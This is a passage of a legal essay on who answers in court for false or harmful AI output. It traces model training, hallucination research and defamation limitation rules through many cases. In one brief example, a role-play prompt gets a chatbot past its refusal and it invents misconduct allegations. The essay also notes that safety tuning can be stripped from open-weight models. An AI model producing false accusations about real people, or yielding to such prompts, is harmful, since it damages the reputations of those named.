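# Legal responsibility for AI output: the model's release, each answer, and correction after deployment

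## How an AI answer is produced, and the legal terms the question needs

Legal responsibility for AI output is the question of who must answer in court when text from an AI model harms someone, and for which act. The text may be a false accusation, a wrong dose of medicine or faulty code. Courts have long dealt with newspapers that print falsehoods and manufacturers that sell dangerous goods. In those cases, the wrongful act can usually be dated to the day the paper came out or the goods left the factory. The date is harder to find with a language model, the kind of AI that produces text. A firm trains the model once, releases it in versions and then runs it to answer millions of questions, so an error from training may first reach a reader years later.

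In the pending American case *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge (Adams, 2026) refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit by a filmmaker and activist who alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, most of them about crimes. In his complaint, he traces the problem to 2023 and an older Google chatbot, Bard, which Google merged into its newer product, Gemini, in February 2024. It is not obvious which of these events a court should treat as the wrong. Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, and product liability law, which covers injuries from defective goods, have dealt with similar problems the longest.

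### From training data to answer

The developer is the firm that trains and releases a model, and the deployer is the firm that runs it and returns its answers to users. Often one firm does both, as Google does with Gemini, but a company may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

The developer starts by collecting text, much of it from the internet, then removes duplicates and filters out some of the harmful material. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that these collections are far too large for anyone to vet document by document, so developers filter them in bulk. Any errors the filters miss stay in the training data.

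In pre-training, software runs through this text and has the model calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. The model contains no list of statements about people from which an engineer could delete one.

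Safety tuning adjusts the same weights again, during a stage that developers call post-training. Paid contractors write sample answers, others rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the well-rated ones more probable. The developer can favour refusals in this way, and so influence how readily the model will produce an accusation against a named person. Results differ between models. In 2023 Henderson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, falsely described one of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets, while GPT-4 did not. Lemley had written articles about trade secrets, which may be why GPT-3.5 linked his name to their misappropriation.

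The developer then releases a version, which is one fixed set of weights identified by a name or date. Users' questions do not change these weights, although the developer may use the conversations to train the next version. Any difference between two answers from the same version therefore comes from the steps after release.

The deployer handles most of those steps. It writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that its software places before every conversation. It may also connect the model to a search engine and add the results to the text from which the model calculates its answer. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content checks. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Search results change without the deployer doing anything, because they depend on what other people put on the web. Even a good source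 does not guarantee a good answer. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences.

The user writes the prompt, and small changes in wording can greatly change the answer. When asked plainly what Henderson himself was accused of, Bard refused to answer. When the same question was preceded by "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct with invented quotations. The deployer sometimes influences the wording too. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported on a German case about Google's AI search summaries, in which a summary falsely linking two Munich publishers to scams appeared when a searcher accepted Google's autocomplete suggestion and added the word "scam".

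The deployer's computers produce the answer one token at a time. The software uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No human makes any decisions while this happens. An output filter may then check the finished text and block it, for instance because it links a private person's name to a crime. The deployer chooses the filter and sets its rules. A false statement about someone else has no reader until the text passes any filter and appears on the user's screen.

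### Why one model gives both true and false answers

Traditional software returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, whereas generative AI works by probabilities, so the same input can produce different outputs (Atkinson and Morrison, *Unsettled Law*, 2024). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

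A single draw can determine whether an answer contains a falsehood. Suppose that, partway through a sentence about a little-known accountant, the weights give the word "convicted" a probability of 2%. In 98 answers out of 100, the software draws something else and the sentence ends harmlessly. In the other two, it draws "convicted", calculates the next words from text that now includes it, and adds a court, a year and a prison term. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a snowball effect, in which one early mistake sets off a chain of others. Real answers involve hundreds of draws, and the probabilities change with the user's wording, the search results and the earlier conversation. Two people who ask about the same accountant on the same day may therefore have quite different chances of reading a falsehood.

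A false answer need not come from a false source. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of base models using a sorting test. The test takes a set of statements, half valid and half random errors, and counts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. If the test misclassifies a share *e* of the statements, the model's own output will contain errors at a rate of at least about 2*e*, minus two correction terms that are small in the cases that matter here. The test often fails on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because nothing else in the text helps to tell the right date from a wrong one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

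This holds even if the training text contains no errors, so a developer cannot solve the problem by cleaning the data. It can train the model to say "I don't know" more often, and a model that always did so would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to do this, because most of the tests on which they compete score a blank the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise traces false statements to pre-training, post-training and the moment of answering. A lawyer may therefore be unable to identify a single moment at which a particular falsehood arose.

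### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on the developer's or deployer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The host keeps many powers after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring, limiting use, investigating abuse, adding safeguards, withdrawing access and, as a last resort, shutting the model down. A fix on the host's computers reaches every user at once and need not involve new weights. A changed system prompt or a stricter filter will alter the answers while the model version stays the same.

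Engineers can make a false sentence less likely by tuning the model further, but they can seldom reduce its probability to zero. A filter that blocks every sentence about a person also blocks the true ones.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company can neither add protections against a determined attacker nor revoke access. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Websites that distribute a model can take it down, which will stop many casual users but won't remove copies on private computers. Other people can also retrain the model, remove its safety tuning and distribute the result without the developer's knowledge.

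Once a model's weights are openly released, the power to correct it passes from the developer to others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control. The firm whose training gave rise to a false answer may therefore have no relationship with the firm that could stop it. Some arrangements fall between closed access and open release, such as access for approved researchers only, or a staged release that lets a developer observe the effects before opening the model to more people.

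### Claims, fault and time limits

A claim is a person's right to obtain a remedy from a court for a particular wrong. The remedy is usually money and sometimes an order to stop. Fault is the blameworthy part of the defendant's conduct, which can be intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). Some claims require fault, and those that do not are called strict liability claims.

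A claim accrues when it comes into being, and the limitation period, within which the claimant must sue, normally starts then. Many American states have a discovery rule, which delays the start until the injured person knew or should have known of the claim. A repose period, which EU law calls an expiry period, is a stricter limit. For products, it usually runs from sale or release, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet.

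The US Supreme Court distinguished limitation periods from repose periods in 2014. According to Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), limitation periods are meant to make claimants act promptly, and they start when the claim accrues. Repose periods reflect a legislature's judgment that a defendant should be free of liability after a set time, and they start at the defendant's last culpable act or omission. The company in the case had sold a contaminated property in 1987, more than 20 years before the suit, and North Carolina's repose period was ten years, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp v Waldburger*. A repose period can therefore end a claim before the limitation period has begun, as Downey Brand's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds State Law Claims Cut Offs for Contamination Damages* explains.

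Both clocks need a starting event. The last culpable act is easy enough to date for a company that sold a plot of land in 1987, but much harder to date for a firm that trained a model in one year, tuned it in the next and lets it answer questions today.

### What a claimant must prove

Lawyers call the facts that a claimant must prove the elements of the claim. For defamation in Delaware, Adams lists five:

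- the statement is defamatory in character;
- the defendant published it to a third party;
- it refers to the claimant;
- the third party would understand it as defamatory;
- it caused injury.

Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject, so an answer that only the subject reads is not enough. Under the single publication rule, one mass communication, such as a newspaper edition, counts as one publication however many people read it. The claimant must also prove fault. Under Tennessee law, which Google wanted the court to apply, negligence in failing to find out the truth is enough. An American public figure must prove actual malice, which means knowledge that the statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is, and does not require spite. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication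 had that state of mind, which is difficult when software composed the statement.

A product liability claim has different elements. The claimant must show that the product was defective, normally when it left the seller's control, that the defect caused harm, and that the law covers that kind of harm (chiefly bodily injury and property damage). The defect may be in how the maker built the individual item, in the design of the whole line, or in missing warnings. EU law requires proof of a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. American courts apply strict liability most firmly to manufacturing defects. For designs and warnings, many use a test close to whether the maker acted reasonably. Product liability generally does not cover damage to reputation alone, so a person whom an AI answer falsely calls a fraudster will sue for defamation. Someone who took a wrong dose after relying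 on an answer may try a product claim.

### An invented example: Ms Lind

In this fictional example, a firm both develops and deploys a hosted model. Users ask the model about a Ms Lind 500 times a month, and about 10 of the answers (2%) falsely state that a court convicted her of fraud. The limitation period is one year.

| Date | Event | False answers since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | The firm releases the model | 0 |
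| 1 June 2026 | Ms Lind learns of the false answers and sues | about 150 |
| 1 September 2026 | The firm releases a second version, which lowers the rate to 0.5% | about 180 |
| From then on | The false answers continue at the lower rate | 2.5 more each month |

The figure of 10 a month is an average, and chance would put most months between 4 and 16. Chance also makes the fault hard to detect in testing. A tester who asked about Ms Lind 50 times before the release would have had a 36% probability (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times) of getting no false answers. The tester would need to ask 149 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one false answer, or 598 questions with the improved second version.

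In real complaints, nobody outside the deployer normally knows the rate, because the deployer holds the logs. The falsehood also changes from answer to answer. Starbuck's list includes accusations of sexual assault, of falsely claiming military service and of shooting a man in the leg. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes another suit against Google, whose allegations remain unproven. According to that suit, an AI summary of May 2025 described the claimant as serving a life sentence for three murders, and one of September 2026 described the claimant as a former "drug-dealing kingpin".

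Four events in Ms Lind's history could be the act for which the firm answers. Leaving any discovery rule aside, they treat her suit of 1 June 2026 very differently:

- The release. There is one act, on 1 March 2025. A year from that date ended on 1 March 2026, and Ms Lind sued three months too late.
- The version. Each set of weights counts as one act. For the first version the date is again 1 March 2025, but the second opens a fresh year on 1 September 2026 for the false answers that it produces.
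- The answer. Every false answer that reaches a reader is an act of its own. About 120 of the 150 fall within the year before the suit, and about 30 are too old.
- The failure to correct after notice. The act consists in leaving the model as it is once the firm knows of the falsehood, which it does by 1 June 2026 at the latest. About 30 more false answers reach users between that day and the second version.

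## When repeated communications count as one publication

Long before language models existed, courts had to decide whether to attach legal responsibility to a release or to its later effects. A newspaper prints an edition once but may sell copies of it for years. If one of its stories is false, the law can treat the edition as a single wrong with one date, or it can treat each sale as a separate wrong.

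### One claim for every copy

English judges treated each sale of a defamatory article as a new publication. In September 1830 the *Weekly Dispatch*, a London newspaper, printed an article that defamed the Duke of Brunswick. He had six years to sue for libel, the written form of defamation, but did not. Seventeen years after the article appeared, his agent bought a back copy at the newspaper's office, and the Duke sued over that sale. In *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer* (1849), the court held that the newspaper had published the article again by handing a copy to the agent, so a new six-year period had begun even though the Duke had sent the agent himself.

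Under the multiple publication rule, each communication to a reader gives rise to a separate claim. *The Duty to Correct Your Own Libelous Posts, and the Single Publication Rule*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a 1938 American summary that gives an example. If ten people buy a newspaper that defames someone, that person has ten claims.

Some American judges doubted early on that this made sense for print. In 1886 a Massachusetts court heard a case against a man who had handed out many copies of a defamatory pamphlet. The judges thought the closest comparison was a slander spoken to a crowd, as the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2020) recalled in a case about a newspaper's website. A speaker who slanders someone in front of a hundred people commits one wrong, and the size of the audience affects only how much he has to pay.

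New York's highest court abandoned the old rule for books in *Gregoire v. Putnam's Sons* (1948). A publisher had sold a copy of a libellous book from its stock some time after the book came out. The court reasoned that if that sale were a new publication, the limitation period would never end while a copy remained in the warehouse. The same court explained its reasons more fully in *Firth v. State of NY* (2002). With a mass audience, allowing one claim per reader would permit a great many lawsuits, which could harass and bankrupt a defendant and tie up the courts. The court also thought the change helped claimants, who could now collect all their damages in one case in one state.

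Of these reasons, the worry about a flood of lawsuits applies only when the audience is large. Old claims are a problem even when only one person reads the statement, as the Duke's case had shown, because witnesses forget and documents disappear. Both worries support the same rule for a bestselling book, so judges seldom had to say which mattered more.

### The text of the American rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which summarise the case law of the states. They do not have the force of a statute, but courts often adopt their wording. Section 577A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) starts from the old rule that each communication of a defamatory statement by the same person is normally a separate publication, even if it goes to the same reader twice. It then makes exceptions for a statement that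 several people hear at the same time and for any one edition of a book or newspaper, any one broadcast or film showing, or any "similar aggregate communication". Each counts as one publication.

Each of these counts as a single publication, so the claimant can bring only one action for damages over it. The claimant can recover in that action for the harm suffered in every state. Once a court has decided the action on its merits, the claimant cannot sue the same defendant over the same publication anywhere else.

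The Uniform Single Publication Act, a model statute that states may adopt, contains much the same rule. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Arizona, California, Idaho, Illinois, New Mexico, North Dakota and Pennsylvania have adopted it. Courts in most other states have reached the same result.

Each edition counts as one publication, within limits described in a comment to § 577A. If a newspaper prints the same false statement in its morning and evening editions, there are two publications and two claims. The same applies to a repeat broadcast or a second showing of a film on the same evening. The usual justification is that the publisher intends the repetition to reach a new group of people, and it does.

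### Four jobs for one word

Lawyers use "publication" to settle four different questions. These are easy to confuse because they usually have the same answer for a printed newspaper. Suppose a newspaper prints a false story on 1 March. It sells 50,000 copies in ten states that week, and another 20 back copies over the next three years. The editor learns on 1 June that the story is false. The limitation period is one year.

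| Question | Answer if there was one publication, on 1 March | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How many claims are there? | One, not 50,020 | § 577A and the Uniform Act |
| Which damages can the claimant collect together? | Those from all ten states | § 577A and the Uniform Act |
| When does the time to sue end? | On 1 March of the next year, although back copies are still selling | Court decisions, and statutes in some places |
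| When must the editor have been at fault? | On 1 March, so what the editor learned on 1 June does not count | Some court decisions |

Section 577A deals only with the number of lawsuits and the damages. It sets no limitation period and does not mention what the publisher knew. Courts supplied the starting date for the limitation period, and *Gregoire* did so almost thirty years before the Institute published the section. In 1988 New Hampshire's highest court wrote that, in states with the single publication rule, the claim generally accrues on the day the publisher first releases the finished product for sale. *Hickey v. St. Martin's Press*, a 1996 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, quotes that passage. The date printed inside the book's cover therefore had little bearing on the claim. Florida's legislature wrote a similar starting date into a statute.

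The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that the drafters of § 577A were thinking about the limitation period. They described the exception as one for a communication that two or more people hear at the same time, whereas people read a web page at different times, over years. The post nevertheless favours starting the period at the first posting as a matter of policy, and so do nearly all the courts. The text of § 577A is thus weak support for this rule, and the reasons that the New York judges gave support it better.

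The fourth answer has weaker support. Some courts have reasoned that if a claim accrues on the day of publication, the publisher's state of mind must also be judged as of that day. The National Law Review's *7th Circuit Rejects "Novel Interpretation" of Restatement, Upholds Single Publication Rule* reports that the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, applying Indiana law, held that a defamation claim is complete once the story is published, so what the publisher learns afterwards makes no difference. *You Can't Unring the Bell*, an article for defence lawyers, argues similarly that a publisher with no duty to remove a statement cannot be negligent in leaving it up. The Volokh Conspiracy disputes the courts' inference because a claim cannot accrue before all of its elements exist, and fault is one of them. The reasons for limiting the number of lawsuits don't require the inference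 either. A court could allow one claim, start the limitation period on 1 March and still consider what the editor knew on 1 June.

### From newspapers to websites

The idea of an edition is hard to apply to a website, because the publisher keeps the page, can change it at any time and sends it to each reader who asks. George Firth made these points to the New York Court of Appeals. He had been head of law enforcement at the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, where his duties included buying weapons. On 16 December 1996 the state's Inspector General issued a report called "The Best Bang for Their Buck", which criticised his purchases and his management, and another department put it on the web the same day. Firth filed his claim on 18 March 1998, fifteen months later, although the time limit was one year.

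He argued that every viewing of the report was a new publication, but the judges disagreed. They wrote that a public web page resembles a newspaper or a broadcast "on a far grander scale", and that the reasons for the single publication rule grow stronger with the size of the audience. If each viewing restarted the limitations period, it might never end, and people would hesitate to put information online. The judges applied the rule even though a web page goes only to readers who seek it out.

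Firth also argued, more narrowly, that the state had republished the whole website in May 1997, less than a year before he filed his claim, by adding an unrelated report about the Department of Motor Vehicles. The court disagreed because nobody could infer that the state had added the second report to bring the first one to new readers, or that adding it had that effect. On Firth's view, a publisher would have had to build a separate website for every new document to avoid restarting the limitation period for earlier ones.

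Other states followed New York. In 2020, the Massachusetts Appeals Court repeated a federal court's observation that every state court to consider the question had applied the single publication rule to information online. The claimant, Robert Wolsfelt, had found two articles about his arrests on the website of the *Gloucester Times* when he applied for a job in 2013. The limitation period was three years, and he sued in June 2015, more than three years after the first article was published. He asked the court to count the period from when he found the article. The court refused because the discovery rule protects people who could not have known of their claim, and a search for his own name would have turned up the article.

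### What still counts as new

A later edition or a new format restarts the limitations period. New York State courts treat the paperback of a hardback book as a new publication, and do the same for a newspaper article that reappears in a later edition. They do not treat continuous access to an old article through hyperlinks as a new publication. In each case the judges look for a separate decision by the publisher to put the statement before a new audience, so delayed delivery of the old edition is not enough.

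A website publisher may instead rewrite the page. In *Petro-Lubricant Testing Laboratories, Inc. v. Adelman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a changed online article is a republication if the change to its defamatory content is "material and substantive". The law firm Thompson Coburn gives two examples from the case. The original post called a man named Wintermute "a violent, raging drunk", and the revised one called him "a dangerous and violent alcoholic". This was the same accusation in other words, so it did not restart the limitation period. The original post also accused him of forcing workers to listen to and read white supremacist material, while the revised one accused him of regularly subjecting them to rants against religion, minorities, Jews and Catholics. This change was large enough for a court to treat the article as a republication. The claimants still lost, because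 the article was a fair and accurate account of a complaint filed in court, and the law protects such accounts.

The test depends on what the words accuse someone of, so even a heavily reworded version can be the same publication, while a short insertion can create a new one. Some updates are hard to classify. The *Gloucester Times* added a line above each of its articles about Wolsfelt to report the outcome of the criminal charge, and left the article below unchanged. He argued that the later of these updates republished the article beneath it. The Massachusetts judges did not decide the point, because they held that the article was a fair report of an arrest. On his argument, a newspaper would expose itself to a new claim by telling readers how a case had ended.

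The American Law Institute is replacing its 1977 text, and its members approved a first draft of new defamation rules on 20 May 2026 (ALI, 2026). The draft has a separate § 5 on "Single and Multiple Publications", and lawyers may cite the draft as the Institute's position until the official text appears (ALI, *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*). The professors drafting it, Lyrissa Lidsky and Robert Post, explain in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that the old text came before the internet and takes no account of AI. Post adds that a person publishes a defamatory statement only if they know the content of what they pass on. That requirement was easy to meet for an author or editor but is harder to meet for a library or social media platform. The draft changes the rules for such distributors.

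### The English reform

English courts kept the Duke of Brunswick's rule into the internet age. In 1999 *The Times* published articles that linked Grigori Loutchansky, a businessman, to serious crime. He sued over the printed articles, and a year later he sued again over the copies still in the newspaper's online archive. In *Loutchansky v Times Newspapers* (2001), the newspaper asked the Court of Appeal to adopt the American rule. The court declined, so each time a reader opened an archived article, it counted as a new publication and started a new one-year period for suing. The judges did not think this would burden archives heavily. A newspaper that knew of a dispute could attach a notice warning readers not to take the article as the truth, and that would normally remove its defamatory effect.

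*The Times* then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the rule infringed its freedom of expression, but lost in *Times Newspapers v United Kingdom* (2009). The newspaper had left the articles online for a year after the first suit without any warning to readers, and the judges did not consider it excessive to require one. They added that, barring exceptional circumstances, a suit brought after a long delay might well interfere disproportionately with the press. *UK Considers Introducing Single Publication Rule for Defamation* (Freen, 2009) reported that the British government was consulting on whether to keep the rule.

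Parliament replaced the earlier rule for England and Wales in the Defamation Act 2013. Section 8 applies when someone publishes a statement to the public and later publishes the same statement, or one that is "substantially the same". A claim over the later publication is then treated as having accrued on the date of the first. The claimant has one year from that date to sue, although a judge can allow a late claim where fairness requires it. The section does not apply if the manner of the later publication is "materially different", and a judge may consider how prominent the statement has become and how widely it has spread. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a story that moves, perhaps with its words unchanged, from several clicks deep in a website to the home page.

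Section 8 does only one of the four things the American rule does: it sets when the limitation period starts. Parliament could do this without adopting the rest of the rule. Each later publication still gives rise to a separate claim, but that claim is treated as having arisen on the date of the first publication. The section therefore does not limit the number of claims or require a court to judge the publisher's conduct as of that date.

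It also set different limits on which communications count as one publication. "Substantially the same" allows some variation in wording and does not require identifying an edition. The later statement must come from the same person, so a second newspaper that copies the story starts a separate limitation period. The first publication must also be to the public or a section of it, so a confidential report to one employer does not start the period for what the sender later tells another.

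English law now keeps out petty claims through section 1 of the same Act, under which a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court required evidence of the statement's actual effect on readers, or facts from which a judge can infer it. A claimant who sues over one late reader will often fail this test, whether or not the claim is in time. But a judge in the later case *Amersi v Leslie* observed that publication to a few people can cause very serious harm. *How Online Defamation Cases Are Decided*, a book chapter on these cases, argues that the two sections together have tilted the law too far against people defamed online.

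### Records that someone sends on request

In all the cases so far, anyone could buy or open the publication containing the statement. A credit bureau, by contrast, keeps a file on each person, much of it supplied by banks and shops, and sends a report only to a lender who asks for one and is entitled to see it. The person it describes may not know that the report exists. Of the older forms of communication, a credit report is the closest to a chatbot's answer to a single user.

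The leading American decision concerned a credit report that Weeland Hyde saw in 1983. The report, from a bureau called Chilton, listed an unpaid debt of $452 to Hibernia National Bank. Hyde telephoned to say that the entry was wrong and learned that he had to complain in writing, but did not do so. Three years later Diner's Club refused him a credit card. He got another copy of the report, found the same entry and sued in July 1987 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute that requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures. The Act then allowed two years to sue from the date on which "liability arises".

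In the Fifth Circuit's *Hyde v. Hibernia National Bank in Jefferson Parish* (1988), the federal appeals judges considered four possible dates for a claim of negligence:

- the date that state law would choose;
- the bureau's failure to use reasonable procedures;
- the day on which the consumer saw the report;
- the day on which the bureau sent it to a lender.

They declined to start the clock on the date of the careless procedures because no report existed yet. They also rejected the day the consumer saw the report, because possessing a false file or showing it to the consumer does not legally injure the consumer. The claim is complete only when a report does harm, which is usually when it reaches a lender.

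The 1986 report might still have been just a repetition of the 1983 one. Hyde had argued for a continuing violation, in which case the wrong would have lasted as long as the false entry did. The judges thought that each report was a distinct event, and they declined to apply the single publication rule. Legal writers had defended that rule partly by arguing that a newspaper story does most of its harm at once and then fades. A confidential report can harm its subject as much when a second reader receives it as when the first did. Hyde might have lost one line of credit in 1983, and he lost another in 1986. His failure to complain for three years could reduce his damages, but it did not start the limitations period for a report that Chilton had not yet sent.

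*Hyde* concerned a statute, and Congress has since rewritten the time limit that the judges were interpreting, but their reasoning spread to defamation. In a Florida case, an agent of the telephone company Bell South reported to the credit bureau Equifax in August 1993 that Michael Musto had not paid for damage done by his trucking business. Several lenders turned Musto down from 1996 on, but he did not discover the report until January 1997, when a tyre company received a copy. He sued in March 1997. Florida allowed two years, so his claim was well out of time if the period began with the report to Equifax.

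In *Musto v. Bell South Telecommunications* (1999), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that the limitations period started anew with each credit report. The court reasoned that because the reports are confidential, a person may not learn of them until long after the first one. It also reasoned that a credit report is likely to reach only a few lenders, so there is no danger of the endless lawsuits that the single publication rule exists to prevent.

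### Two doctors and the Data Bank

The National Practitioner Data Bank is a confidential register of American health professionals. Federal law requires a hospital to report to it any decision that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, and other hospitals consult it before they take the doctor on. Courts have disagreed about whether each consultation is a new publication.

Dr Greg Swafford, a family doctor in Tennessee, lost his place in a health insurer's network in 1991. The insurer and its partner reported this to the Data Bank in August 1991, citing substandard care, which he said was false. The Data Bank told him about the report in January 1992. Tennessee allowed one year to sue, and he sued in June 1993. At least three institutions looked up his record before or after he sued. One was Baptist Hospital, which Swafford said looked it up in July 1992. None turned him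 away, but he said he had to defend himself to each.

In *Swafford v. Memphis Individual Practice Association* (1998), the Tennessee Court of Appeals held that each report from the Data Bank gave rise to a separate claim. The defendants had argued that a report becomes openly accessible once the Data Bank stores it, like a book or newspaper in circulation, and that any injury occurs then. The judges rejected that comparison, relying on *Hyde* and other credit cases. They reasoned that each report answered a specific request from an authorised institution on a separate occasion, and that only a few institutions were ever likely to ask. They also quoted a 1985 law review article on credit files, which argued that stored information "does not constitute a report until someone asks for a readout". A claim over the original report to the Data Bank was too late, but a claim over any report the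 Data Bank had sent out in the year before the suit was in time, so the court returned the case to the trial judge to find the dates. In a footnote, the judges left open what would happen if the general public could search the Data Bank.

Swafford had known of the false entry for well over a year when he sued, and he could foresee that hospitals would look it up. The defendants argued that he should have sued within a year of learning about it. The judges held, as a California court had in a 1989 credit case, that the time limit for suing over a later publication does not start with an earlier one, even if the claimant knew of the earlier one. They also used the California case to link the defendants to the later reports. The insurer had not sent those reports, but a person who supplies a defamatory statement is liable when someone else repeats it, if the repetition was reasonably foreseeable.

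The judges did not apply this reasoning to Swafford's claim of conspiracy to defame him. The limitation period for that claim ran from the conspirators' last act, which was their own last message to the Data Bank, because nobody alleged that the Data Bank had joined the conspiracy. The reports to hospitals therefore counted against the insurer in the libel claim but not in the conspiracy claim.

Dr Sualeh Ashraf, a heart specialist, had his dispute with a Florida hospital decided under the law of two states, which first hurt his case and later helped it. The hospital revoked his privileges after an internal inquiry, and on 17 December 2008 it reported the revocation and the inquiry's 22 findings to the Data Bank. He sued in October 2014, saying he had lost work because of the report as recently as the month before. His lawyers argued that the hospital was liable for the later reports because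 it had intended or foreseen them. Most American courts hold people liable for repetition of their defamatory statements if they foresaw it.

In *Ashraf v. Adventist Health System* (2016), Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal ruled against the doctor. It held that the report was published once, in December 2008, so the two-year limitation period had ended long before he sued. The judges acknowledged *Swafford* and similar rulings elsewhere but preferred a federal judge's 2010 decision in a case brought by another Florida doctor. They distinguished *Musto* because a credit bureau does not warn the people it reports on, whereas the Data Bank sends doctors a copy of any report about them and has a procedure for disputing it. They also worried that a doctor could keep applying for jobs and get a new claim each time the Data Bank answered a hospital's query, much as the Duke of Brunswick had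 got one by sending for a newspaper. Because the question was important and new in Florida, they certified it to the state's supreme court.

Ashraf then applied for a job in Tennessee, did not get it, and sued the hospital's parent company there in September 2017. A magistrate judge recommended dismissal, reasoning that Tennessee's highest court would not follow *Swafford*. In *Ashraf v. Adventist Health System/Sunbelt, Inc* (2018), Judge Samuel Mays of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee concluded that it would, and let the claim go ahead nearly ten years after the report.

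Mays followed *Swafford* reluctantly. He wrote that its reasoning did not persuade him, because limitation periods are meant to provide finality and a trial about events of 2008 would have to rely on old memories, with documents missing. *Swafford* was also unpublished, and no Tennessee court had cited its treatment of the single publication rule in twenty years. There was even some evidence that the Tennessee Supreme Court would disagree with it. In 1999 that court had refused to let a nurse sue over statements that she herself had to repeat to employers, partly because she could then have decided when the limitation period started and how many claims she had. But a federal judge who applies state law must predict what the state's highest court would do, and *Swafford* was the only Tennessee decision on the point. The ruling is a careful prediction that adds very little support for *Swafford*'s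 reasoning.

### Why the record cases disagree

The facts that the judges treated as important differ less than the outcomes:

| Decision | Who sent the later reports | Did the claimant know of the entry early on? | New period for each report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, 1988 | The defendant credit bureau | Yes | Yes |
| Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, 1999 | Equifax | No | Yes |
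| Tennessee Court of Appeals, 1998 | The Data Bank | Yes | Yes |
| Florida Fifth District Court of Appeal, 2016 | The Data Bank | Yes | No |
| U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, 2018 | The Data Bank | Yes | Yes, as a prediction of Tennessee law |

All five cases involve confidential delivery to one reader at a time, so that feature cannot explain why they split, but it does explain why the website cases are no guide to them. The Massachusetts Appeals Court knew of only one decision that had refused to apply the single publication rule to electronic material, *Swafford*, and distinguished it because the Data Bank is confidential. The registers differ from the website in *Firth* because they have no large public that receives the same page. Readers' requests do not distinguish them, since the *Firth* report also went only to people who asked for it.

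The subject's chance of finding out explains the difference between the two Florida courts, but not *Hyde* or *Swafford*, in which the claimant knew all about the entry and still won on this point. It is also a better reason to start the limitation period later than to allow a separate claim for each communication. Tennessee courts have a discovery rule for libels that a person could not reasonably have found, and a similar rule would have saved Musto's suit without making each report a new wrong. Florida has no such rule for defamation, so time runs from publication whether or not the claimant knows. The Fourth District's judges seem to have used the multiple publication rule to protect claimants whom a discovery rule would protect elsewhere.

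Who sends a report should matter more than most of these opinions allow. Chilton sent both reports about Hyde, so the one in 1986 was a new act for which it could be held responsible. The Florida hospital reported once, under a legal duty, and the Data Bank sent the later reports. A court needs the further rule about foreseeable repetition to treat those reports as the hospital's own, as *Swafford* openly acknowledges. A firm that runs a chatbot and returns each answer itself is in Chilton's position, while a developer that has published its model's weights and left others to run them is closer to the hospital.

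These distinctions reflect an older disagreement about the purpose of the single publication rule. The judges in *Musto* and *Swafford* thought it was meant to prevent a flood of lawsuits, so they saw no reason to apply it to communications with a dozen hospitals or lenders. The Florida judges in *Ashraf*, and Mays on his own account, thought it was meant to secure finality, which a single determined claimant can defeat. None of the five decisions comes from a state's highest court, and the text of § 577A does not settle which purpose is correct. Its wording better supports *Swafford*, though, because separate publications are the general rule and the aggregate communication is the exception. A party who wants a single limitations period therefore has to show that there was an aggregate communication.

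## Whether each AI answer is a new publication

A deployer facing a defamation suit will usually want one limitation period for all its model's answers about a person. The person's lawyer will reply that each false answer is a publication of its own, with its own claim and its own period. That reply rests on four premises:

1. Telling one person is enough for a publication.
2. The firm that runs the model does the telling, and the user does not.
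3. The firm's software composes the answer for that particular request.
4. The answer is not part of one mass communication.

The argument uses premises 1 and 2 to show that the firm is a publisher, and premises 3 and 4 to show that each answer is a new publication. Premises 3 and 4 are harder to defend.

### One reader is enough

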